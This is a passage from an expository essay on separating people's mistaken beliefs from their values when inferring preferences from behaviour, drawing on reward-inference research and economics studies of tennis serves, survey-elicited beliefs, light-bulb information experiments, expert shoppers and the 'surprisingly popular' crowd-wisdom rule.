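"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) found that learning a demonstrator's systematic mistakes from data could work better than assuming the wrong kind of mistake. But the benefit was much smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planning calculation with a network that approximated it. The paper concluded that, for the foreseeable future, analysts would need to combine learning from data with knowledge of particular human biases.

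That conclusion depends partly on the network used, a type introduced in 2016, and Shah and colleagues expected better networks to help. *Supervised Reward Inference* later proposed learning to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. Economists have instead studied real people, using models in which much less has to be estimated from the data.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

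A professional tennis player presumably wants to win. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used this assumption in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* to study whether top players aim their serves to the receiver's left, right or body. The reward is 1 if the server wins the game and 0 otherwise. The unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely they are to win the point if it does.

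These chances can depend on the score and on where the last few serves went. A model that left these chances and the server's choices unrestricted would have 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. Anderson and colleagues inferred beliefs using models with 33 parameters.

If a tennis player mixes serve directions in the best possible way, each direction must give him the same chance of winning. Otherwise he could do better by using the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most of the elite pairs they studied. They calculated that the best serves, given the actual chances, would raise Rafael Nadal's probability of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt. Their finding of unequal chances is contested, because earlier studies, including one with nearly 500,000 serves, had found equal chances.

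Anderson and colleagues attribute the missed opportunities mainly to false beliefs. Given the beliefs that their best-fitting model assigns to the servers, the servers choose almost perfectly. But much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumption that servers choose well apart from small random disturbances, which leaves false beliefs as the only possible explanation for a consistently bad choice.

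Anderson and colleagues explain that the fitting procedure shifts the estimated beliefs until all three directions look equally good to the server, which is how the model accounts for his use of all three. The procedure could estimate the same beliefs for a server who varied his serves out of habit.

The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the analyst assumes the server looks. Anderson and colleagues compared models in which servers try to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. The whole-game model usually fitted badly, because it implied that servers were far too pessimistic about their chances. The current-point model fitted best most often.

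Winning may not be the players' only goal, either. In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) used the same public database to study how much risk players take when serving. A hard serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss. Dupuy assumed that players judge this trade-off perfectly, and asked whether they also enjoy winning long rallies.

Of 151 male players, 119 seemed to place extra value on winning a rally, and the effect was statistically significant for 76 of them. They served more cautiously than someone who cared only about winning would. Averaged over all 151 players, this lowered their chance of winning a point on their own serve by about 0.39 percentage points. Dupuy estimates that it also cost them about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

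Dupuy has some independent evidence for this reading. Players often say that enjoying the game matters a lot to them, and top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies from the back of the court, although the server wins roughly 45% of his points with unreturned serves. Players who wanted to save energy would favour shorter points, so that motive can't explain their caution.

But a shared mistake could also explain this. If most players overestimate how often a harder second serve would miss, they will serve too cautiously even if they care only about winning, and Dupuy's model would represent that mistake as a love of rallies. Dupuy takes the players' beliefs as given and infers a second goal, whereas Anderson and colleagues infer false beliefs from a goal they treat as known. Both could be right, since they study different decisions. An analyst who relies on a known goal still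 needs a reason to think it is the only one.

### Does the same misconception carry over?

To apply beliefs inferred from a task with a known goal to a task with an unknown goal, the analyst must assume that the person makes the same mistake in both. Suppose the player who misjudged the tube by 50 cm misjudges a different tube by only 20 cm. Without a correction, the analyst would be wrong by 20 cm about where she was aiming, but with the earlier correction, the analyst would be wrong by 30 cm in the other direction. If both of her errors point the same way, the correction helps only when the second is more than half as large as the first.

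Sometimes people make no second error, as with water leaving a garden hose. If the player waters a rose with a hose, an analyst who corrects for her error with the tube will conclude that she meant to water whatever is growing 50 cm to the left.

Shah and colleagues call this kind of assumption strong. They think people probably plan the same way for variations of one task, but have different biases in different tasks because they use rules of thumb suited to each. The Lunar Lander study supports only the claim about variations of one task. The assistant used beliefs learned from some people to help others, but all of them were landing the same craft at the same nine sites.

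A known goal can also change how hard people think. The Indian loan officers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had the known goal of judging accurately, and the order of the files swayed them much less when more of their pay depended on accuracy. An analyst who measured the error under flat pay would overcorrect when judging the choices of people with more to lose.

An analyst can partly test the assumption by learning people's beliefs from all but one of the known tasks and checking whether those beliefs predict what people do in the remaining one. In Lunar Lander, this would mean learning from eight landing sites and predicting play at the ninth. If the prediction fails, the beliefs don't carry over even between similar tasks. If it succeeds, people may still think differently when they pursue a goal of their own.

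When beliefs do carry over from the task to ordinary life, they can reveal values that ordinary behaviour hides. Suppose Bill held the valve theory of thermostats but thought it sinful to act on it. Someone offered him a prize for warming a cold test room to 68°F as fast as possible, and he turned the dial to 85. An observer who then saw him choose 68 in his own cold house would know that he believed he was making himself wait, and could infer that something about the higher setting bothered him. But if his conscience also stopped him from choosing a higher setting in the test room, the observer would wrongly conclude that he understood thermostats.

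## Measuring and correcting what people believe

The analyst of the cold remedy could simply ask the two people what they expect. Suppose one says that the remedy has a 40% chance of curing her overnight and the other says 60%. With these beliefs in place of the assumed 0.1 and 0.3, the equations become

0.4u + k = 0

0.6u + k = 2

so u is 10 and k is −4, which is right. The analyst lacked only the average belief, and asking supplied it.

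For decades economists avoided asking people about their beliefs, on the principle that one should believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for the evidence behind this principle and found little. Some of it came from the 1950s and early 1960s, when people's descriptions of how they expected their household finances to change predicted their purchases poorly. Economists began asking for beliefs as probabilities on a large scale only in the 1990s.

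### Asking for a percentage

Earlier surveys asked people whether they were "very likely" or "fairly likely" to lose their jobs. But one person can call a chance "fairly likely" that another would call "not too likely", and neither phrase can be used in an equation as a percentage can. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, a national telephone survey that Manski designed with Jeff Dominitz, interviewers first explained the percentage scale (2 or 5 percent may be "almost no chance") and had people practise by giving the chance of rain tomorrow.

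People answered these questions as willingly as other survey questions and used the whole scale, typically rounding to the nearest 5%. Critics had expected them to refuse or to answer only 0, 50 or 100. This rounding has little effect on the remedy because it shifts an answer by at most 2.5 percentage points, which moves the estimate of k by at most 0.25.

The answers are also informative. Manski describes a 1992 survey that asked older Americans to estimate their chance of living to 75. Those who died within two years had given an average estimate of 45%, compared with 65% among those who survived.

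A survey question has to measure the belief that drives the choice. Dominitz and Manski asked students what they would earn at 30 with a college degree and without one, and deliberately gave no reason why a student might end up with or without the degree. A student who imagines *choosing* college may picture herself with better grades than she has, and report what that person would earn. Similarly, a woman who takes a cold remedy only for her mildest colds might report its chance of curing a mild cold. The analyst should also ask what she expects if she doesn't take it. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of waking up well with the remedy and a 20% chance without it, only the 40-point difference gives her a reason to take it.

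Asking people what they expect can reveal an error that most of them share. In 1994, women in the labour force put their chance of a burglary in the coming year at 17% on average, but a year later only 3% of a new sample said they had had one. Men expected 16%, and the rate was 5%. Both sexes were about right on average about whether they would have health insurance. Suppose a woman who puts the chance of a burglary at 17% would pay up to $170 a year for an alarm that prevents all burglaries. Avoiding a burglary is then worth about $1,000 to her. An observer who assumed that she knew the true rate of 3% would infer a value of nearly $5,700, and might conclude that she cares unusually strongly about her belongings.

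### Using the answers in a model of choice

For a decision with many steps, the analyst replaces b in the soft Bellman equation with people's stated beliefs and solves for the reward as before. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews several dozen economic models that use survey answers about expectations. In some of them, using the answers greatly changes the conclusion.

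Wang studied how smokers decide whether and when to quit. Smokers underestimate how much smoking shortens their lives, so a model that assumes they know the truth will overestimate their impatience. When Wang used smokers' own expectations instead, the estimates showed them to be substantially more patient. The model that assumed accurate beliefs had absorbed a false belief about health into its estimate of how much smokers care about the future.

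Kapor and colleagues studied parents applying for school places in an American district, many of whom misjudged their children's chances of admission. The district's system rewarded parents for listing schools strategically, which is hard to do well with wrong beliefs. Kapor and colleagues estimated that families would be better off under a system in which parents could do no better than list schools in their true order of preference. A planner who assumed parents knew their chances would have concluded that the same change would make families worse off.

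Bellemare and colleagues studied the ultimatum game, in which selfish and fair-minded proposers can make the same offer. They asked proposers how likely the other player was to accept. A model that used these answers predicted offers better than one that assumed proposers' beliefs were correct, including offers the researchers hadn't used to fit it. They also allowed for a proposer's preferences influencing the beliefs she reports. Someone who takes the remedy every night might likewise exaggerate how well it works to justify the habit, and the analyst would then mistake part of her preference for a belief.

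Bonhomme and Denis (2023), in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, use stated beliefs to predict choices without working out the reward at all. They write a person's choice as

y = φ(x, π, z) + ε

where y might be how much she spends this year, x her income, π her beliefs about next year's income, z other facts such as her savings, and ε a random disturbance. They estimate π from her survey answers, estimate φ by regression, and then calculate how y changes when x and π do. The effect of a permanent tax therefore has two parts, one from the lower income she has now and one from the lower income she expects. With Italian data covering two survey rounds, they found that beliefs about future income mattered for predicting how taxes affect spending.

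In the remedy example, an analyst using this method would find that the log-odds are −4 + 10b. At a belief of b = 0.2 they would be −2, so the analyst could predict that people would mostly refuse the remedy, without having to decide which part of the formula is a value. But neither person holds a belief of 0.2, and as Bonhomme and Denis explain, without further assumptions the data support predictions only within the range of beliefs that people hold. Extending the line from 0.4 down to 0.2 relies on the soft-optimal rule.

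They also have to assume that φ stays the same after the change, and that people fully adjust their beliefs to the change. If a tax takes 10% of income, everyone expects 10% less next year. People may not adjust their beliefs as fully when a health agency tells them that their favourite remedy rarely works.

### When the answers are wrong

If people's answers are too high by e on average, the analyst will estimate k as −4 − 10e. Adding more people won't help, because a shared error in reporting beliefs has the same effect as a shared error in the beliefs themselves.

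This may have happened when American 15- and 16-year-olds estimated their chance of dying before age 20. Their average answer was 20.3%, while the historical rate was 0.4%. Manski calls the result startling because the same teenagers gave largely sensible answers about things like finishing school.

Suppose one of these teenagers treats a reward due at age 20 as worth 80% of the same reward today. An analyst who used the historical death rate would conclude that she is impatient, while one who took the 20.3% at face value would conclude that she is perfectly patient but doubts she'll live to collect it. Which analyst is right depends on whether she acts on the belief she reported.

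Careless answers can mislead the analyst even if they are right on average. Suppose a large group's answers about the remedy averaged 0.5 but were as unreliable as the answers about stocks in Choukhmane and Earnest's survey, which had a correlation of 0.52 when people answered twice. The random part of the answers is unrelated to people's choices, so people seem to respond less to their beliefs than they do. The estimate of u falls to 0.52 × 10 = 5.2, and k becomes 1 − 5.2 × 0.5 = −1.6. The analyst would then predict that people who learned the true chance would take the remedy for 36% of colds, when they would really take it for 12%. If the mistakes in the two answers are unrelated, asking everyone twice lets the analyst correct the estimate by dividing 5.2 by the correlation of 0.52.

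Some people who say 50% mean that they have no idea. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* describes work that questions whether people have well-defined probabilities in mind at all. Manski suggests letting people give a range. If the two people's ranges averaged 0.4 to 0.6, k would lie between −5 and −3, and the value of the remedy at its true chance would lie between −3 and −1. The analyst would then know that the two people are better off without the remedy. To decide this, the analyst only needs to know that their average belief is above 0.3.

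An experimenter can also pay people for accurate answers. Suppose she states a chance of x, and loses an amount equal to the squared distance between x and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she wakes up well and 0 if she doesn't. If she believes the chance is b, she expects to lose

b(1 − x)² + (1 − b)x²

This is smallest when x equals b, so she does best by being honest, as long as she doesn't mind risk. But somebody has to check the outcome, which is often impossible in a survey. And nobody can check what would have happened if she hadn't taken the remedy on a night when she did.

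Paying people for accurate answers doesn't help when they act on beliefs they can't put into words. For example, someone may describe a ball's flight wrongly but throw it accurately. An analyst could pay her to hit a target, compare her throws with her answers, and use whichever belief fits the throws.

A questionnaire can also leave out a belief that affects people's choices. Suppose both people falsely believe the remedy stops them giving the cold to their children, and this adds 2 to their reason for taking it. To produce the same choices, their real dislike of the taste would have to be −6. An analyst who asks only about waking up well would get truthful answers of 40% and 60% and still conclude that k is −4. Kempton learned about the valve theory of thermostats by interviewing people at length. If he had asked only how warm they expected the house to get, he might have missed it, because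 people who hold either theory can give the same answer.

### Telling people the truth

An analyst who doesn't trust the answers can instead tell people the truth and watch what they do. If the health agency publishes the trial and both people believe it, the true reward predicts that they will take the remedy for 12% of their colds, or two or three out of twenty. The mistaken reward, with k at −1, predicts 73%, or about fifteen out of twenty.

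The analyst can use the experiment to tell the two rewards apart even if nobody in the sample knew the truth beforehand, because it compares each person's choices before and after she receives the information. But the analyst has to assume that people believe the information, that it changes nothing else, and that they aren't trying to please whoever provided it. The next table shows the results for an analyst who knows that u is 10 and makes these assumptions even though they may be false.

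| How people respond | Their beliefs afterwards | Average use | k, if the analyst assumes they believe 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They ignore the information | 0.4 and 0.6 | 69% | −1 |
| They move halfway to the truth | 0.3 and 0.4 | 38% | −2.5 |
| They believe it completely | 0.2 and 0.2 | 12% | −4 |
| They believe it and also start to worry about side effects, which costs them 1 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 5% | −5 |

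If people don't believe the correction, part of the original error stays in the estimated reward. If the correction gives them new worries, or they give up the remedy to please the experimenter, the estimate moves too far the other way. When people doubt the correction but also want to please the experimenter, the two errors can cancel out and make the result look better than it should.

### An experiment with light bulbs

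Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, ran an experiment like this on light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs use a quarter of the electricity of incandescent ones and last about eight times as long, but in 2010 Americans had them in only 28% of the sockets that could take them. Perhaps people disliked the bulbs or didn't realize how much money they could save.

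The experiment had 1,533 participants from a national online panel. Most of them made 15 choices between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at different prices. At one extreme, the fluorescent bulb was free and the pack was $10, and at the other, the prices were reversed. They then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. The experimenters picked one choice at random and carried it out, deducting the price from a $10 budget, so people had a reason to choose what they wanted.

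The treatment group read on one screen that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent bulb. They also answered a quiz question about the difference. The control group read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and sales trends.

When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. If the information only corrected mistakes and drew attention to costs, then an observer who took the earlier choices at face value would have undervalued the fluorescent bulb by $2.30. Allcott and Taubinsky call the assumption that the information had no other effect "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach".

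By the end of the quiz, 89% had typed the correct answer of $40. But when a later survey asked how much electricity costs would fall, only about 30% of the informed group gave an answer that matched the screen. The information had a 34% larger effect on the people whose answers matched. This suggests that the others hadn't fully absorbed it and that $2.30 is too low. Or people who care more about money may be better at remembering how much they can save.

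To check whether people were trying to please the experimenters, Allcott and Taubinsky also told about half of the informed group about the bulbs' drawbacks, such as their mercury and warm-up time. People who read only about the savings raised their valuation by $0.35 more than those who read about both. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the standard error was $0.56, so a true difference of more than a dollar is quite possible. More reassuringly, people's guesses about the purpose of the study varied widely, and those who tend to adapt their behaviour to others didn't respond more strongly.

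The screen may also have reminded people of costs they already knew about. Allcott and Taubinsky couldn't distinguish this effect from a change in belief, because people's estimates of the savings varied too widely. A reminder is harmless if it leads people to consider something they care about, but if it makes them think about money more than they would want to, it distorts the second set of choices too.

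### Choices that survive the correction

About 23% of the informed group still chose incandescents when the prices were equal. Allcott and Taubinsky treat this as a matter of taste in their main analysis. On that assumption, banning incandescents would make consumers worse off by $0.44 per package sold, because people who strongly prefer them would lose more than misinformed people would gain.

However, many people in the informed group valued the two packages almost equally and switched when either became slightly cheaper. If they cared about the full $40 saving, they would have to dislike fluorescent bulbs by almost exactly $40, which would be a strange coincidence. Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that this unexpected cluster makes up about 38% of the informed group.

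These people may have expected to break the bulb or throw it away long before eight years were up. If so, they could have believed every number on the screen and still been right to ignore most of the saving. Or perhaps many small savings on future electricity bills didn't feel like much to them. If that was a mistake, and the people in the cluster really value the fluorescent bulb about as much as the rest of the group does, the same ban would benefit consumers by $1.22 per package.

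Allcott and Taubinsky also gave information to shoppers in four large home improvement stores. It raised the fluorescent bulbs' share of purchases by only 0.4 percentage points, and they could rule out an increase of more than 5.8 points with 90% confidence. Some shoppers were willing to switch, since an extra 20% discount raised the share by about 10 points. Nobody asked the shoppers what they thought the bulbs would save, so they may have already known from the store's displays, not believed what they heard, or not cared.

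Asking people again after they receive the information can separate these explanations. Suppose that after the health agency publishes its trial, a different group still takes the remedy for 73% of colds. Their log-odds of taking it are 1, and u is again 10.

| Chance of a cure that they now report | k | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −1 | They believe the trial and don't much mind the taste |
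| 0.35 | −2.5 | They partly believe the trial and mind the taste somewhat |
| 0.5 | −4 | They dislike the taste a lot and don't believe the trial |

The analyst should ask how likely the person thinks the remedy is to cure her own next cold. She may accept that it cured one in five people in the trial and still be sure that it works for her. If asked only what the trial found, she will say 20%, and the analyst will think she takes the remedy because she doesn't mind the taste, not because she is confident it will work. The analyst should also ask what else she thinks the remedy does, in case she is taking it to protect her children.

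Measuring beliefs both before and after people receive new information is better still. Koşar and O'Dea describe a study by Wiswall and Zafar that combined questions about students' expectations with new information to estimate how they choose a college major. In the remedy example, suppose the woman who believed 0.4 moves only halfway to the truth and reports 0.3. This drop of 0.1 in her belief lowers her log-odds from 0 to −1. The analyst can work out that u is 10 and k is −4 from her answers and choices alone, without assuming that she shares her tastes with anyone or fully believed the agency.

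This requires her answers to change along with the beliefs she acts on. If she says 0.2 out of politeness when she believes 0.3, the analyst will calculate that u is 5 and k is −2. Both numbers are wrong, but they give the remedy a value of −1 at its true chance, so the analyst will still correctly conclude that she is better off without it.

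## Comparing with people who do not hold the misconception

Most misconceptions are common but not universal, so an analyst can often find someone who knows better. In the earlier group of ten, only one person has read the trial of the cold remedy. She knows that its chance of working is 0.2, while the other nine believe it is 0.5. All ten have the same tastes, but the nine take the remedy for 73% of their colds and she takes it for 12% of hers.

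Suppose someone tells the analyst which of the ten people has read the trial. Assuming all ten have the same preferences, the other nine would also take the remedy for only 12% of their colds if they knew what she knows. The analyst can conclude this without reading the trial, asking anyone about their beliefs or working out how much anyone dislikes the remedy's taste.

An analyst who also knows the true chance, and that u is 10, can calculate the others' error. The informed woman's log-odds are −2, which equals 10 × 0.2 + k, so k is −4. The others' log-odds are 1, which equals 10b − 4, so they believe 0.5 and their error is 0.3. Pooling relies on differences between people, and it works here because she doesn't make the error that the other nine share.

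The choices show only that the two sides' log-odds differ by 3, though, not which side is right. If the nine were right and the tenth were too pessimistic about the remedy, well-informed people would take it for 73% of their colds, and the record would look the same. A wrong guess about who is informed sometimes implies an impossible probability, which exposes the mistake, but not always. If the nine had believed 0.35, an analyst who knew the true chance and took them to be informed would give the tenth a belief of 0.05, which is a possible probability. The analyst therefore needs other evidence of who is informed, such as people's training or test scores.

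### What pharmacists buy for a headache

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose of the same ingredient. People who buy Bayer may get something from the name, such as reassurance, or they may wrongly think the pills work better. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at what experts buy for themselves.

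In their model, a shopper buys the national brand if she thinks it is worth the extra price. Suppose she thinks Bayer is worth $5 more than the store's aspirin, but would think it worth only $1 more if she were well informed. She pays the extra $4.30, and would be $3.30 better off with the store brand. Her responses to different prices would reveal only the $5. To learn the $1, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that informed and uninformed shoppers really get the same benefit from a brand, so that informed shoppers' choices reveal that benefit for everyone.

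The purchase records came from a panel run by the market research company Nielsen. Panel members scan the barcodes of what they buy, and the records cover more than 77 million shopping trips by 125,114 households between 2004 and 2011. In surveys, members gave their occupations and tried to pick the active ingredients of five brands of headache medicine from a list. The average respondent got 59% right, nurses 85%, pharmacists 89% and physicians 90%.

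The average household bought store brands for 74% of its headache pills, compared with 91% for households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping. Some of the remaining 9% may come from days when the store brand had sold out, or from other members of the household, since pharmacists who lived alone bought national brands only 5% of the time. The gap between 74% and 91% is about 1.3 in log-odds. An observer who assumed that everyone knew what pharmacists know would add this gap to their estimate of how much ordinary shoppers value a brand.

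Pharmacists differ from other people in more than knowledge, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases of the same kind of pill in the same chain, region and quarter. They also adjusted for income, age, race, household composition and home ownership. The next table shows how much more often, after these adjustments, people with some expertise bought store brands.

| Shoppers | Product | Increase in store-brand share, in percentage points |
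| --- | --- | --- |
| People who know all five active ingredients, compared with people who know none | Headache pills | 19 |
| Pharmacists and physicians | Headache pills | 15 |
| Other health care workers | Headache pills | 8 |
| Pharmacists and physicians | Salt, sugar and baking soda | 0.2 |
| Chefs | Salt, sugar and baking soda | 12 |
| Chefs | Headache pills | 11 |

The 19 points could partly reflect thrift, because someone who wants to save money may read labels and learn the ingredients along the way. Occupation is better evidence, because thrift is rarely why people become pharmacists. Employee discounts and free samples don't seem to explain the result either, since the difference was still 14 points among shoppers who weren't currently working.

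If pharmacists just cared less about brands than other people do, they should also buy more store-brand salt and sugar, but they don't. Chefs are harder to interpret. They buy more store-brand salt, as their expertise would suggest, but they also buy more store-brand headache pills, by nearly the same margin. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over to pills. Chefs may instead care less about brands in general, in which case much of the 12-point difference for salt and sugar comes from preference.

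Being a pharmacist or physician lowers the chance of choosing the national brand by about a quarter on average across 50 categories of health products. Across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef lowers it by only 2%. Unless the chefs are mistaken too, most of what people pay extra for branded food therefore seems to reflect what they like.

### When experts want different things

Suppose the people who have read the trial dislike the taste of the remedy slightly more than everyone else does, so their k is −5. Their log-odds are 10 × 0.2 − 5 = −3, while the public's log-odds at its average belief of 0.5 are still 1. An analyst who assumes equal tastes attributes the whole difference of 4 to belief, divides by 10, and estimates the public's error as 0.4 when it is really 0.3.

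In general, if the informed people's value for swallowing the remedy is k_E and everyone else's is k, the analyst infers an error of

m̂ = m + (k − k_E)/u

where m is the real error. The analyst also gives everyone the informed people's tastes:

| Informed people's real k | Their log-odds | k that the analyst gives everyone | Error that the analyst infers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | −3 | −5 | 0.4 |
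| −4 (same as the public) | −2 | −4 | 0.3 |
| −3 | −1 | −3 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the informed people hardly mind the taste, so they take the remedy exactly as often as the misinformed public. The analyst sees two groups behaving alike and concludes that nobody is making a mistake.

Bronnenberg and colleagues argue that any remaining difference in tastes would make them underestimate the public's error. Physicians probably care more than most people about getting good medicine, so if national brands really are better, physicians should be more inclined to buy Bayer. But tastes could differ in the other direction. A familiar name may comfort someone who knows little about drugs but not a pharmacist who handles them all day. If the comfort is real, the public has a good reason to pay for Bayer that pharmacists lack, and an analyst who uses pharmacists as the standard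 will count some of that preference as error.

In one test, they looked only at shoppers who named every active ingredient correctly and fully agreed that store brands were just as safe. If pharmacists and physicians had unusual tastes, they should still buy differently from the other shoppers in this group. The difference shrank from 15 points to 3, which supports the assumption of equal tastes. But the standard error was 3.8 points, so the data are also consistent with a true difference of 10 points.

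The method also assumes that knowledge doesn't change how well a product works. Believing in a branded painkiller may make it relieve pain better, through the placebo effect. In that case, a shopper who learned that the pills were identical would save $4.30 but get less pain relief. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method would wrongly count this as a gain.

### Nutritionists and sugary drinks

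Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) applied an expert benchmark to sugary drinks to work out how heavily governments should tax them. *Designing a just soda tax* accepts their benchmark as reasonable and describes it as what people would drink with "the knowledge of a nutritionist and perfect self-control". The benchmark needs to include self-control because someone can know exactly what soda does to her and still drink more than she wants to.

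An analyst who measured only knowledge would get the wrong answer, because knowledge and self-control go together. According to *Sin Taxes*, a summary of this work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, people with lower incomes drink more sugary drinks, know less about nutrition and report less self-control. They are also more likely to say that they drink more sugary drinks than they should. Suppose a poorer man drinks two cans a day and a richer one drinks half a can. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to knowledge would be including the effect of self-control and any effect of income on what people like to drink. The analyst has to measure knowledge, self-control and income, and compare people who differ in only one of them.

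Pharmacists' taste for quality might make the public's error about aspirin look smaller than it is, but nutritionists' tastes probably make the public's error about soda look larger, because people who care a lot about their health are more likely to study nutrition. Suppose the average person drinks 100 litres a year, and a nutritionist with the same income and self-control drinks 70 but would have drunk 85 without her training because she cares more about her health. Knowledge then explains only half of the difference between them. A tax meant to bring everyone down to 70 would push people below the amount they would choose if they were fully informed.

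No profession consists of people with perfect self-control, so this half of the benchmark relies on self-reports. Someone who says she drinks more soda than she should may mean that she regrets it, or she may enjoy every can and give that answer only because she thinks a sensible person would. In the second case, an analyst who treats her answer as evidence of poor self-control will count some of her real liking for soda as a mistake.

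### Finding the informed people without an answer key

For many questions, nobody has a test of who is right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find a correct minority by asking each person to answer the question and to predict what share of other people will give each answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted on average.

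Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. Together, the two groups predict more yes answers than there are, so the rule picks no.

A model with idealized respondents shows why this should work. Suppose people know that 95% of them would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 67% would if it weren't, but they don't know for certain which is the case. Each person's prediction is then an average of 95% and 67%, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. In one version of the model, the people who say yes predict 86% and the people who say no predict 71%:

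(2/3) × 86% + (1/3) × 71% = 81%

The actual share is 67%, because Philadelphia is not the capital. The average prediction always lies between the two possible shares, while the actual share is one of those two, so the correct answer gets more votes than people expect. Giving more weight to confident people wouldn't reliably identify the correct answer, because Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions with opposite correct answers can produce exactly the same votes and levels of confidence.

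An analyst who hasn't read the trial could still use the rule on the cold remedy by asking the ten people whether it cures more than one cold in three overnight, and what percentage of people will say yes. Suppose the nine who believe 0.5 say yes and predict 98%, while the woman who read the trial says no and predicts 90%. The average prediction is about 97%, but only 90% say yes, so the surprisingly popular answer is no. This gives the analyst a reason to treat the woman as the informed one and use her choices as the benchmark. She can also use the rule on questions that nobody can check, such as whether people would have recovered as quickly without the remedy.

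Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted fairly even splits, so their predictions added little information to the votes.

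Later tests on future events have been less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to predict the results of American football games, the 2018 US elections and basketball games:

| Events | People asked | Correct by majority vote | Correct by the surprisingly popular rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
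| Football | All the students in the study | 54% | 51% |
| Football | Those who did best on a football quiz | 59% | 60% |
| Elections | Everyone in an online sample | 79% | 80% |
| Elections | Those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77% | 72% |
| Elections | Those who did best on a politics quiz | 80% | 83% |
| Basketball | Mostly members of online basketball and betting forums | 66% | 67% |

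The rule helped a little among people who had shown they knew the subject, and it did worst among people who only claimed to. The differences are too small to support firm conclusions. In basketball, for example, the rule's advantage was six or seven games out of 465. Rutchick and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Lee and colleagues on football, in which the rule did worse than a majority vote even among self-described experts.

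Other researchers have built on the idea. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends it from single answers to rankings. Rankings are harder because five options have 120 possible orders, and nobody could predict how many people would choose each one. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use people's predictions about each other to give more weight to likely experts who have no track record. On 500 yes-or-no problems, their method did significantly better than the existing methods they compared it with. This is close to what the analyst in the remedy wants, a way to pick out the informed people.

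None of this helps when nobody knows the answer. An answer wins only if more people give it than the group predicted. If nobody gives the correct answer, its share is zero, which can't exceed the predicted share. Suppose all ten people believed that the remedy worked half the time. They would all say yes to the analyst's question and might predict that 98% of people would. "Yes" would then be surprisingly popular, and the rule would select the misconception.

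A few careless answers can make the rule look better than it is. If two people in a hundred answered no by accident and the group had predicted that only one would, the rule would pick no, which happens to be right. The same kind of accident could make it pick the answer that the Earth is flat. The proof assumes that people know how the votes would split if each answer were true, but people who have never considered the correct answer can't know that. Prelec and colleagues say that the rule finds the best answer given the evidence people have, and that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

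### Errors that experts share with the public

Experts can make the public's mistake in a milder form. Suppose the doctors haven't read the trial of the cold remedy either. They have seen many patients take it and get better, and they put its chance of working at 0.4. They have the same tastes as everyone else, and their log-odds are 0. An analyst who knows the true chance is 0.2, and assumes the doctors know it too, calculates that k is −2 and that the public puts the chance at 0.3. The analyst therefore detects only a third of the public's error and mistakes the other two thirds, which the doctors share, for a weaker dislike of the taste.

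Physics students make errors about curved tubes and asylum judges make errors about streaks, which suggests that training alone does not make someone a good benchmark.

In their art experiment, Prelec and colleagues asked 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students with no training in art to place each of 90 modern artworks in one of four price ranges. The professionals were better at telling expensive works from cheap ones, but both groups strongly favoured the ranges below $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing a range above $30,000, and there was only a 10% chance that a majority of the professionals would do so.

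Each professional had a sensible reason to guess low, since expensive works are rare. But they all leaned the same way for that reason, so a vote made the error worse. The surprisingly popular rule corrected it by accepting a work as expensive when only about a quarter of the panel said so. This worked because some of the professionals recognized the expensive works.

An analyst who took the typical professional as the benchmark would miss an error that professionals share with the public. Suppose a painting would sell for $100,000 at auction, but its owner thinks it is worth $5,000 and won't pay $300 a year to insure it. Most gallery managers would also undervalue it and turn down the insurance. The analyst, who knows the auction price, sees professionals and the public making the same choice and concludes that neither group much minds the risk of losing $100,000.

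## Assumptions that separate beliefs from values without new data

Sometimes an analyst has only an old record of choices, and can no longer ask the people in it what they believed, set them a task with a known goal, or find out which of them were better informed. The analyst can still try to separate their beliefs from their values by assuming something about one or the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some such assumption is unavoidable, and that a general preference for simple explanations can't replace it.

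### Why simplicity is not enough

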